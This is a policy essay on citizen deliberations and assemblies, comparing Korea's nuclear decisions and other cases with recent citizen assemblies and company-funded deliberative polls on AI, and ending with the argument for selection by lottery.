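In January 2026 the government decided to build two more large reactors, this time using opinion polls instead of a deliberation. President Lee Jae-myung, who belongs to the same party as Moon, had inherited the plan when he took office in June 2025. He called for a review because the public had had too little say, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International (2026). In October 2025, Park Sang-deok of Seoul National University's nuclear policy centre reported in slides that the energy minister, Kim Sung-hwan, had promised to decide on new reactors after hearing *gongnon*, a word that can mean public opinion but also forms part of the Korean name for the 2017 deliberation.

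South Korea's ministry held policy forums on 30 December and 7 January, and two companies polled the public from 12 to 16 January. *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the minister confirmed the reactors on 26 January. This process was not deliberation in the sense used for the 2017 exercise, because the forums included no random sample of citizens and the poll respondents were not briefed or given a chance to discuss the question.

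These are the main results, in per cent. Most come from Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*, and The Financial News (2026) printed the split between "definitely" and "preferably":

| | Gallup Korea, by interviewer | Realmeter, by automated call |
|---|---|---|
| People polled | 1,519 | 1,505 |
| Nuclear power is necessary | 89.5 | 82.0 |
| Nuclear power is safe | 60.1 | 60.5 |
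| New reactors should definitely go ahead | 32.5 | 43.1 |
| New reactors should preferably go ahead | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| The plan should stop | 22.5 | 30.8 |

Total support was 69.5 per cent in the Gallup poll and 61.9 per cent in the Realmeter poll. (The ministry's figure for Gallup is 69.6, presumably because of rounding.) The gap of nearly 8 points is more than twice what chance would normally produce with samples of this size, so the two companies evidently reached different people or got different answers from similar ones. People who stay on the line for a recorded voice may hold stronger views, which would explain why Realmeter found more people firmly in support and more people opposed.

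In Gallup's poll, the largest group thought the reactors should "preferably" go ahead. After a month of study, these respondents might well change their minds or attach conditions to their support.

The results of earlier polls also varied widely with their wording. Asia Economy's *Climate Ministry to Decide on New Nuclear Plant Construction Next Month* (2026) cites a survey from the first half of 2025 in which 62.8 per cent wanted to expand nuclear power. In October 2025 Gallup offered the choice of expanding, maintaining or reducing it, and 14 per cent chose expansion, while 37 per cent wanted to keep the current level. These figures can all be accurate, because some people who favour two new reactors may see them as replacements for old ones, but they do not show how much nuclear power people want.

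The ministry had not disclosed the pollsters' names or the questions in advance. It said that publicity might attract mainly people with an interest in the subject, or influence the answers. This precaution was reasonable, but it prevented critics from objecting to the wording in time. The ministry could have shown the questions to both camps in confidence.

Five days before polling began, Minister Kim Sung-hwan told the second forum that Moon's government had contradicted itself by refusing to build reactors at home while exporting them (Asia Economy's *Minister Kim Sung-hwan Criticizes Moon Administration* (2026)). On 21 January, when the ministry published the results, Lee said the issue had become "too politicized" and suggested following popular opinion (The Blue Roof's *Koreans Warm Up to Nuclear Power*). The Financial News called the decision a white flag on the phase-out.

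A network of 43 civil and religious groups objected that the government had relied on "rushed opinion polls" without enough public debate. They asked what would happen to the extra radioactive waste and how people would escape if several reactors failed at once (Agenzia Fides' *No to the construction of two new nuclear power plants* (2026)). The published poll results do not cover either issue.

A deliberation would probably have approved the reactors too. Support led opposition by 31 points in the less favourable poll, and the lead in 2017 changed by only about 10 points over the exercise. But participants could have set conditions, as they did in 2017, and the government had time to ask for them because the new reactors are not due until 2037 or 2038 and no half-built site was costing money every week.

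Local people had somewhat more say over the location. Two districts applied to host the large reactors, and an expert committee appointed by the operator inspected both and surveyed residents. It chose Yeongdeok in June, according to World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026). Two of the reactors cancelled in 2017 were planned for Yeongdeok. The district's population fell from 113,000 in 1974 to 38,000 in 2016, which helps explain why its leaders wanted a nuclear plant.

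### Japan's goal of zero

Japan's government said only that it would consider the result of its 2012 deliberative poll along with public hearings and written comments, most of which opposed nuclear power. On 14 September, six weeks after the forum, ministers announced a strategy to make zero nuclear power possible in the 2030s. Under it, reactors would close after 40 years, only those the new regulator judged safe would restart, and nobody would build new ones.

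Participedia overstates the poll's influence by calling this pledge a direct result of it. The hearings and comments also favored zero nuclear power, and fewer than half of the poll's participants had supported that option.

The strategy also conflicted with its own goal of zero nuclear power. The government let work continue on reactors it had already approved, including one at Ohma in northern Japan. With a 40-year life, Ohma would have run into the 2050s or later. The government also planned to keep reprocessing spent fuel, which makes little sense for a country that intends to stop using the plutonium it recovers. Business groups opposed the zero goal, as did Aomori, the northern prefecture that hosts the reprocessing plant, and American officials raised concerns. On 19 September the cabinet declined to adopt the strategy, and said only that it would take the document into account and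 keep its policy flexible.

The Liberal Democratic Party won the general election on 16 December, and the new prime minister, Abe Shinzo, ordered a fresh review. A 2014 plan described nuclear power as an important source of constant supply. In 2015 the government set a target for nuclear power to supply 20 to 22 per cent of electricity in 2030, which falls within the highest and least popular of the three scenarios in the poll.

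Voters had a right to change the government, and most of them were probably thinking about the economy rather than reactors. But the old government had left its successor very little to repeal, because parliament never wrote the goal of zero nuclear power into law. It had limited reactors to 40 years of operation in June 2012, with one possible extension.

### South Australia's nuclear waste

South Australia shows what can happen when participants reject something their government wants. In May 2016 a royal commission, an official inquiry led by the former state governor Kevin Scarce, advised the state to pursue a business storing other countries' spent nuclear fuel. The commission estimated that the income would exceed the costs by more than A$100 billion over the project's life. Parliament would have had to change state law, which prohibited such a facility.

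Jay Weatherill, South Australia's Labor premier, held two citizens' juries. The first, with about 50 members, chose the issues in the commission's report that most needed public discussion. The second, with about 350 members, met for six days in October and November. Weatherill's government asked it under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the opportunity to store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds of the jurors said it should not do so under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to manage the project, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented.

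The words "if any" allowed the jurors to reject the project outright. If they had been asked only which safeguards it needed, they would have listed safeguards without deciding whether it should go ahead.

Eight days after the jury reported, Weatherill said the whole state should decide by referendum and the Aboriginal community at any proposed site should have a veto. He would hold the vote only if the main parties agreed to it, and the Liberal opposition had already turned against the plan. Weatherill dropped the plan in June 2017, and the Liberals, who won the next election, did not revive it.

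A referendum is a respectable way to follow up a citizen body's advice, and British Columbia had promised one before its assembly proposed a new voting system. Weatherill announced his referendum only after the jury had disagreed with him, so people could easily see it as a second attempt to win approval. The jurors got the outcome they wanted partly because of their vote, but the opposition's withdrawal of support may have mattered as much.

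### Jeju's hospital

The governor of the island of Jeju openly overrode the verdict of a deliberation on a for-profit hospital. The master's thesis *제주 공론조사 제도적 개선방안 연구* (Kim Geun-young, 2019) compares the case with the Korean deliberation on nuclear power. The Chinese developer Greenland had built the hospital under a special law allowing foreign medical institutions on the island. Opponents feared that a licence would lead to similar hospitals elsewhere in the country and weaken the national health insurance system.

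In October 2018, 58.9 per cent of the 180 participants voted to refuse the hospital a licence and 38.9 per cent to grant it one. The organising committee recommended refusal, and the governor, Won Hee-ryong, said he would respect the recommendation as far as possible. On 5 December he licensed the hospital, but allowed it to treat only foreign patients. He cited possible claims for damages, relations with China, the jobs of staff already hired and the island's reputation among investors.

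The risk of a lawsuit was real. Kim Geun-young describes another foreign-backed project on the island, a resort whose compulsory land purchases the Supreme Court annulled in 2015. Work stopped, and the province faced the prospect of very large claims from the investor. But Won knew about this kind of risk before the deliberation began. If the risk ruled out a refusal, the province should not have offered participants that option. Otherwise, he needed a better reason to override them. The province had also helped bring Greenland to the island, so it was badly placed to accept either answer.

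The hospital never treated a patient under this licence. Greenland did not open it by the legal deadline, and the province revoked the licence in April 2019. The company sued, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the revocation was unlawful. The participants had asked the province to refuse the licence in the first place, and it reached a similar result at much greater expense.

A city that consults an assembly after signing an AI contract can face the same problem. A city that must sign before the vote should negotiate a clause that lets it end the contract without penalty if the assembly votes against the system.

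### Do people deliberate better when the result will count?

*Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compares Korea's 2013–2015 consultation on spent nuclear fuel with its 2017 deliberation on the reactors. The two used similar methods, but only the 2017 exercise led to clear recommendations that the government accepted. Shin and Lee explain the difference mainly by what they call credible empowerment. In their account, participants put more effort into reaching a judgment, and reach it in time, when they expect the government to act on it. That expectation depends on what the government announces and how it has treated the public in the past. Shin and Lee also attribute part of the difference to how sensitive the issues were and to a learning effect. They advise governments to send an explicit signal before each exercise and to build credibility over the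 longer term.

The explanation is plausible and fits the recruitment rates. People were much more willing to take part in Korea than in Japan, where the government had made no firm promise. However, the Japanese volunteers had to travel to Tokyo in August, which may also have discouraged people from taking part.

Two cases are too few to separate the effect of a promise from the other differences between them. For example, the 2017 question was much easier to answer and act on than the earlier one about nuclear waste. A promise is also not enough by itself. The 2018 deliberation on university entrance produced no clear winner, even though the government was waiting to act on one.

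The Jeju case is a further problem for the theory. Its participants reached a clear majority, so they may have trusted the governor, but he then overrode their verdict and gave future participants a reason not to trust him. If Shin and Lee are right, a government that overrides one verdict makes later deliberations worse, including those that other officials organise.

### Why implementation rates are hard to interpret

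International figures on what governments do with recommendations look encouraging. The OECD's 2020 report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* collected 289 cases of citizen deliberation and had implementation data for 55. In 42 of those 55 (76 per cent), public authorities had implemented more than half the recommendations. They had implemented all of them in 20 cases and none in six.

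The share of all cases in which authorities did more than half of what participants asked could be anywhere from 15 to 96 per cent, depending on what happened in the other 234. It is probably below 76 per cent, because officials have more reason to publicise recommendations they have carried out than ones they have dropped.

One problem that would remain even with complete data is that counting accepted proposals treats a new bicycle rack and a new tax as equal. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 500 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain, most of which were not mini-publics. Proposals that cost a lot, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the administration were less likely to survive. A council could therefore report a high acceptance rate while rejecting the most important proposals.

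Another problem is deciding what counts as implementation. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened others. Ministers said they were carrying out most of the rest. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre judged that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent of the proposals in full. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had reflected their proposals.

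Officials also get credit for things they would have done anyway. The Korean cabinet's 2017 promise of more renewable energy matched what participants had asked for, but it was already President Moon's policy. In South Australia, the government could implement the verdict without taking any action.

Whether a government followed the results also depends on when one checks. At the end of 2017, Korea had adopted both of the participants' main verdicts, but by the end of 2022 only the verdict on the reactors was still policy. Japan's poll would have counted as a success for the zero option in mid-September 2012 and as a failure two years later. Jeju's would have counted as a failure in December 2018 and as a qualified success the following spring. Implementation rates should therefore include the date of the check, and should separate recommendations that changed a government's plans from those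 that matched existing plans.

### What a commissioner can promise beforehand

A sponsor cannot guarantee that its successors will keep a policy, but it can make it harder for anyone to ignore a verdict quietly. Suppose that a city council wants an assembly to decide whether a one-year trial of live face-recognition cameras should continue. Before inviting anyone, it could publish these commitments:

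1. If more than half the participants vote to end the trial, the police will switch off the cameras within 14 days. If more than half vote to continue, the council will renew the trial for 12 months at the same places. On a tie, the trial ends.
2. The council will answer every other recommendation within 60 days. It will suspend the cameras if it misses this deadline.
3. For each recommendation, the answer will name the official responsible and the completion date, or give the reason for refusal. It will also say whether the council had already planned to do it.
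4. After a year, an independent auditor will report on what the council has done, and the participants can comment. A council that wants to reverse the verdict earlier will publish its reasons and put the question to a new random sample.

A written promise should say which results the sponsor will follow and what could release it from the promise. In Gdańsk, Poland, the mayor agreed in advance to carry out any recommendation supported by at least 80 per cent of an assembly's members. This threshold makes the promise easier to keep, but it lets a minority of just over a fifth block a proposal. The council in the example is asking one yes-or-no question and could accept either answer, so a simple majority is enough. It could reserve the right to depart from the result if a court forbids the cameras or if somebody shows that the briefing contained a serious error. It should not include an exception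 for "the public interest", because that would cover almost anything.

A deadline alone does not ensure that a government responds on time. Ireland's government promised to respond within four months to each report from its Constitutional Convention, which met between 2012 and 2014, but it missed the deadline for several. Suspending the cameras if the response is late gives officials a practical reason to finish on time. The Korean government did not need such a rule in 2017 because every week that construction was paused cost money.

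Giving reasons for each refusal is the easiest of these commitments to make. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the law requires politicians to discuss the recommendations in public with the citizens and explain any they reject. A rule like this would not have stopped Won from rejecting the recommendation, but he would have had to set out the legal risk in writing, and the participants could have asked why nobody had told them about it. A separate answer to each recommendation also lets readers see whether the council accepted only the easy ones.

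Someone needs to be responsible for the later review. South Korea's Committee no longer existed by 2022, so no official body had the job of asking Yoon's government why it was abandoning the vote for less nuclear power. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could have that job, and could start a review whenever a government changes course or a supplier replaces the AI system. Asking a new sample of citizens before reversing a verdict would also have made sense in Korea in 2026, because eight years had passed and opinion had clearly moved. A government would then know whether people reached a different verdict after the same kind of study, not only whether they answered polls differently.

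A future council can repeal all four commitments by a vote, though it would have to do so in public. Sometimes it should repeal them, since an election gives it a better mandate than an old assembly does.

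## What citizen assemblies on AI have done so far

Citizens in more than a dozen countries have deliberated about AI, but no sponsor has given them a choice as definite as whether to finish or cancel two reactors. Most of the groups wrote general rules. The councils, ministries and companies that received the rules had usually promised only to consider them.

### Snohomish County, Washington, 2026

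Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents, according to Barrett and Greene, and is the largest place in the United States to have held a citizens' assembly. Jillian Youngblood, director of Civic Genius, which organised the assembly, says that journalism prompted the choice of subject. Reporters at the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS had shown from public records that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. However, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, dates the county council's 3–1 vote for the assembly to July 2025, before the reports appeared in late August.

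Civic Genius sent 15,000 letters to random addresses and selected a cross-section of Snohomish County from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Each participant received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. The assembly met for three weekends in May and June 2026.

The organisers say that 40 residents took part, but reporters who covered the sessions counted 29. The votes support the lower figure, because one proposal received 79 per cent, which is 23 votes out of 29, and no number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79 per cent. Some people may have dropped out after the first weekend.

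The assembly's speakers included university professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. On the first weekend, participants questioned experts in technology, law and government, then saw a list of the AI tools the county already used. These included cameras that read licence plates and a program called Cora that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers. Some participants were surprised that so many decisions had already been made. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an automated operator, and wrote proposals on sheets around the room for others to comment on.

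The last weekend was for voting, which participants did anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80 per cent to pass, or 24 of 29 votes, so any six people could block one. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. They included these:

- People, not AI systems, make all final decisions.
- Staff say when they have used AI to answer a resident's email.
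- The county tells residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system.
- Residents have legal recourse if the county leaks their data.
- A "human oversight board" of independent experts, residents and county employees classifies systems by risk and audits them.

The proposal that got 79 per cent was for the county to use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. If all 29 people voted, it failed by one vote. The organisers still listed it in the final report as having "broad support", along with others that got between 50 and 80 per cent. This was probably the most contentious issue the assembly discussed, and the council can treat the result as either a failure or broad support.

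### Who was missing, and what the council did

No county employee spoke to the assembly. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the independence of the process, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Several participants objected that they were writing rules for people they could not question. Nate Nehring, one of the two council members behind the project, had recommended sending staff from the IT department.

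The participants were right to complain. In South Korea, the nuclear side made the same argument when the Committee asked the reactors' operator to stay out of the campaign, and the Committee gave way. County staff could have told the assembly how often Cora's suggestions were wrong, or what officers do when a camera flags a car. The organisers could have protected the assembly's independence by inviting critics of those tools to the same session.

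Some participants also wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, said facilitators kept steering them back to the assigned question, which concerned the county government's own use of AI. Youngblood replied that the assembly had to concentrate on that question. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix.

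In late June, about two and a half weeks after the assembly's last vote, the council halted data centre construction for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). Nothing links this decision to the assembly, which had not yet presented its report. But it shows that the county faced an urgent choice about AI, and that the sponsors had asked its citizens a different question.

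The council had resolved only to support the assembly's process and formally receive its recommendations. HeraldNet expected the council also to say which proposals it would adopt and why it refused the others. Assembly members were due to present their report on 8 July, and Richmond (2026) covered the council's recognition of their work a few days later in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Jared Mead, the other council member behind the project, said that the council probably could not adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away.

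Nearly four months later, Mead and Nehring were listed as speakers for New America's online discussion of the assembly, *Assembling in the Age of AI*, on 2 November. By then the press had reported no council vote on any of the 35 recommendations. Four months is not long for a local government to write an ordinance, and Ireland's government has taken longer to reply to its assemblies. But the council had set no deadline by which to judge whether it is late.

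### French-speaking Switzerland, 2025

The AI Center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva and funded it jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in citizen panels, designed the programme.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a survey, 177 of those volunteered for the assembly, and the organisers drew 40 by a weighted lottery. The 40 members met for four days over two weekends in November 2025.

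The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is unusually open about who volunteered. About 44 per cent of the survey's respondents had a university-level education, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers. People well to the right politically made up 11 per cent of the respondents and 7 per cent of the volunteers. The lottery lowered the share with university-level education to 37.5 per cent and raised the share on the right to 8 per cent. The lottery could not correct for the roughly 6,300 people who never answered, and the organisers think the technical subject put some of them off.

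The participants chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals about them. Some are quite concrete:

- a new federal office for AI
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label to certify that a work is by a human being
- a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI
- an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules

The label is an example of what a small body can add to a survey. In the survey, 90 per cent agreed that AI systems should always tell users that they are machines. The assembly instead proposed marking what people make, which may be easier to enforce because the maker has a reason to apply for the label.

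The participants' best-known line, "AI, good servant, bad master", comes from the preamble. They also ask there for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own, but none of the 20 proposals sets such a limit.

The choice of speakers is a weakness. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the centre that organised and helped fund the assembly, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. The other named speakers were two members of parliament and a representative of CH++, a group that promotes technological competence in Swiss politics. In one of its 20 proposals, the assembly then called for lasting public funding for AI research, with its host, EPFL, among the examples. The participants may well have reached this view on their own, since 57 per cent of the survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, far more than trusted technology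 companies. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Even so, before recommending money for its host, the assembly should have heard from someone who would spend it differently.

No authority had promised to respond to the proposals. The organisers described them as a basis for academic, institutional and political discussion. In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé hoped to extend the exercise to the whole of Switzerland.

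### Ireland, Belgium and an English experiment

In 2024 the Irish patients' organisation IPPOSI brought together a citizens' jury of 24 people on AI in health care. IPPOSI runs no hospitals and buys no software, so the jury could only advise those who do. An Irish parliamentary committee later proposed a larger, national assembly on AI.

Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, in the first half of 2024. They met over three weekends to set out a citizens' view of AI in Europe. They had little left to decide because negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The European Parliament approved the law in March 2024, while the panel was still at work, and member states gave their final approval in May. If the panel had met two years earlier, it could have told ministers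 which uses of AI its members wanted the law to ban.

In 2019, researchers in Manchester worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, to run two English juries of 18 people, each lasting five days. The jurors had to choose between imaginary AI systems, some more accurate and others better able to explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they generally preferred accuracy. For recruiting staff and handling people who had committed minor offenses, they gave explanations at least as much weight. The juries were not deciding on real deployments. They do show that ordinary people can weigh accuracy against explanation and reach different answers for different uses, a difference that a general request for "transparency" would have hidden.

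### The polls that AI companies paid for

The largest exercises have been deliberative polls run by Fishkin's centre at Stanford, now called the Deliberative Democracy Lab, with money from technology companies. In October 2023 Meta sponsored one on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals over a weekend. People from each country deliberated separately, in their own language. A control group, which the Korean deliberation lacked, consisted of another 1,108 people who answered the same surveys without deliberating.

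Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on video discussions among 166 small groups. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue to speak, prompting people who had been silent and stepping in if anyone was rude. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts.

These are the percentages who agreed with some of the statements and proposals, before and after the weekend:

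| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| They should use them if the user is informed and can delete the history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
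| They should say that they are bots in every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |

Participants came to think better of AI but turned against chatbots that use their conversations without telling them. In the United States, support for the version with safeguards rose by nearly 11 points while "do not know" answers fell by 8, so much of the rise came from people who had been unsure. Opposition to the version without safeguards rose by 16 points and support fell by almost 10, so some people must have changed their minds. Other opinions did not change. In Germany, the share willing to let chatbots draw on a user's online activity with permission stayed at 58 per cent.

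The figures in the table are for participants only. Chang and colleagues also compare them with the changes in the control group.

The researchers' claim that the participants were highly representative of the four countries is too strong. The polling company YouGov recruited them from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, and 9.4 per cent of those it interviewed took part. About 60 per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Four months later, in February 2024, a national Pew Research Center survey found that 23 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap, and weighting the answers by age, sex and education would not remove it.

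Meta held another forum in October 2024, on 19 proposals about AI agents, with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey and about 1,000 in control groups. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted agents to ask before remembering things about them and to be open about the tasks they carry out. The idea that people will feel less lonely with AI lost support in 2024, after gaining support in all four countries in 2023. The change may reflect the different countries, the newer technology or a different briefing.

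In November 2025 six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) took part in a joint forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports the conclusions but not before-and-after figures. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action.

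The companies responded warmly but vaguely. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta's vice-president for AI policy praised the method, but neither named a product that would change. A company that hears only confirmation of its plans has not shown that it would act on different results. The same is true of a government that gets credit for carrying out its own plans. A further forum, with more companies, was due in 2026.

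Company forums also lead more participants to use AI. After the 2023 weekend, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent. In Turkey in 2024, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. It is natural for people to try a product after discussing it for two days, but a sponsor that sells the product gains whatever the participants recommend.

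### Norway and Taiwan: closer to a decision

A Norwegian deliberative poll came nearest to judging particular deployments. The Research Council of Norway funded the project (NORCE, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, "Is the Norwegian public sector ready for the AI revolution?"), and Fishkin's lab was a partner. Participants considered the use of AI in deciding where to settle refugees, in a programme to get people on welfare into work, and in parole. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, used a control group and found that participants became more supportive of AI in these decisions overall after learning about them. The result is interesting because all three uses affect people with little power to object, but the poll was a research project and no agency was waiting to adopt or drop a system.

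Taiwan's poll came closest to changing the law. In March 2024 the digital ministry and Stanford's lab consulted about 450 citizens on AI and the integrity of online information, when fraudsters were using faked videos of celebrities in advertisements. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers. The poll gave the government useful evidence of public support, but its influence on the law is hard to judge because the government already had strong reasons to act against fraud.

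No sponsor in these cases asked citizens for a yes or no on one named system, which is the decision a licensing officer or purchasing department has to make. A smaller or less publicised exercise may have done so. Still, the omission among the best-known ones is striking, given how many organisations now run such consultations.

None of these cases was a global assembly on AI. Citizens' Track on AI, which wants global citizen deliberation to feed into talks between governments, was still working on a toolkit for local assemblies in September 2026. Meta's forums covered nine countries in two years, but they were separate national polls, and participants never talked with people in other countries. Meta and Stanford had earlier held a poll on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds with more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. This shows that a sponsor with a very large budget can recruit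 worldwide.

### What the citizens asked for

In almost every case, participants said that a person should stay in charge, that people should know when they are dealing with AI, and that people should control their own data. A government could have guessed this list without an assembly, so how far participants went beyond it matters more.

Snohomish County's participants made a rule, without exceptions, that a person must make the final decision, while participants in the companies' joint forum wanted different rules for different risks. The county's rule is less strict than it sounds. If a licence-plate camera flags a car and an officer decides to stop it, a person has made the final decision, even if the officer checked nothing first. The rule would do little to limit the camera's influence on who gets stopped unless the county also specified what the officer must check.

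On disclosure, Snohomish County wanted residents to know whenever they are dealing with AI. Meta's participants agreed that users should know, but after a weekend of discussion far fewer wanted a reminder in every reply, and more wanted one at registration or occasionally. The two positions are compatible because someone phoning a county office has usually not chosen to talk to a machine, while someone who opens a chatbot has. The difference became clear only through the detailed question about timing.

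Limits on particular uses were rare. In Snohomish County, a proposal against replacing whole departments with AI narrowly failed, and the Swiss participants preferred taxing job losses to forbidding them. One group in Snohomish County proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others wanted 5 per cent. This kind of rule is promising because an auditor can check it, but a single figure does not suit every system. A camera that misread 5 per cent of 10,000 licence plates a day would make 500 mistakes daily, whereas the same error rate in first drafts of letters might not matter.

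Snohomish County's oversight board was probably the most practical idea for a technology that keeps changing because, unlike a group that met for three weekends, a board can review each new system as it arrives. It would need a budget, access to suppliers' data and the power to suspend a system, and it will have none of these unless the council provides them.

### Why did opinion warm to AI?

Participants became more favourable to AI wherever organisers measured general attitudes: in the four countries where Meta ran deliberations in 2023, in several of the countries where it ran them in 2024, in Switzerland and in Norway. The Scottish juries on wind farms, by contrast, began mostly in favour and moved towards the middle.

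The Scottish pattern does not fit here, because Brazilians were already the most enthusiastic of Meta's participants and became more so. Growing familiarity with AI is a more likely explanation than sponsorship. Meta sells AI products and EPFL develops the technology, but opinion also rose in Norway, where a public research council paid. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, noted that the 2023 shift was especially marked among people who had known little about AI. Hearing about a translation service or a scheduling tool may reassure people who have only read alarming headlines.

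That would also explain why attitudes in Snohomish County seem to have converged. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI and came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who wanted the county to make the most of AI, left thinking more about its social effects. These are two people's accounts, and the press reported no survey of the group.

If people feel warmer toward AI in general, an official still learns very little about how they view a particular system. Meta's participants came to like AI more but became less accepting of secret use of their conversations, so a sponsor that published only the first result would mislead readers.

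### Measured against the Korean deliberation

| | Decision at stake | Participants | Experts | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 2017 | Finish or cancel two reactors | 471 | Two opposing camps with equal time | To follow the result |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | None; advice on the county's use of AI | 29 or 40 | Academics, AI companies and a foreign politician; no county staff | To receive the report |
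| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | None; advice to society and politicians | 40 | Mainly the host's co-director, with two members of parliament | None |
| Meta, 2023 | None; 38 proposals on chatbots | 1,545 in four countries | Panels of competing experts | To inform research and policy |
| Joint company forum, 2025 | None; advice on AI agents | 503 in two countries | Academics and non-profits | None specific |

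The company polls are as large as the Korean deliberation and have the advantage of control groups. The two assemblies are much smaller. A group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points, although Snohomish County's 80 per cent rule guards well against chance in who is selected. If the county were evenly split on a proposal, a random group of 29 would produce 24 or more votes for it less than once in 3,000 draws. But the rule doesn't protect against bias if the people who answer a letter about AI differ from the great majority who don't.

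Recruiting real people is slow and expensive, so some organisers may be tempted to simulate them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests this approach on the Korean deliberation. The researchers gave AI models the first-wave survey records of 498 respondents, chosen to match the real participants by initial opinion, sex and age. The simulated citizens read both sides' arguments and debated in three rounds. They failed to reproduce either the participants' starting opinions or how those opinions changed. Debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real result than having each reason alone.

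The AI cases fall furthest short on the decision at stake, and this affects the other columns of the table. Nobody in Switzerland or Snohomish County stood to win or lose a contract, so no organised camps fought over the briefing as the two sides did in Korea. The process was more pleasant as a result, but nobody had a strong reason to look for errors in what participants heard. It is also hard to promise to follow a set of 20 or 35 recommendations on subjects ranging from emails to copyright.

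A sponsor could fix much of this without a larger budget. Snohomish County already had a list of its AI tools. The council could have chosen one whose contract was coming up for renewal, such as the licence-plate cameras, and asked the assembly whether to renew it and on what conditions, with both the police and their critics present. The council could have promised in advance to accept the answer to that one question, and participants would still have had time to write wider recommendations.

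## Whether the result can bind people who did not take part

A sponsor that promises to follow a vote binds only itself, but the decision then applies to everybody. In South Korea, 471 people voted on the reactors, and the result affected more than 40 million other adults.

### The case for a lottery

Fishkin's *When the People Speak* (2009) and Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) argue that a random sample can speak for a whole public.

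Part of the argument is about equality. In a referendum with *N* voters, each person has one vote in *N*. In a lottery that picks *n* of them, each person has *n* chances in *N* of selection and, if selected, one vote in *n*. Multiplying the two gives

(*n*/*N*) × (1/*n*) = 1/*N*

Everyone therefore starts with the same expected influence as in a referendum. The lottery then gives a few people a lot of influence, and so a reason to study the issue, and leaves the rest with no influence. The equality holds only among people who would accept an invitation. In South Korea in 2017, people who hung up on the interviewer had no chance of a seat, while a willing adult had roughly one chance in 25,000.

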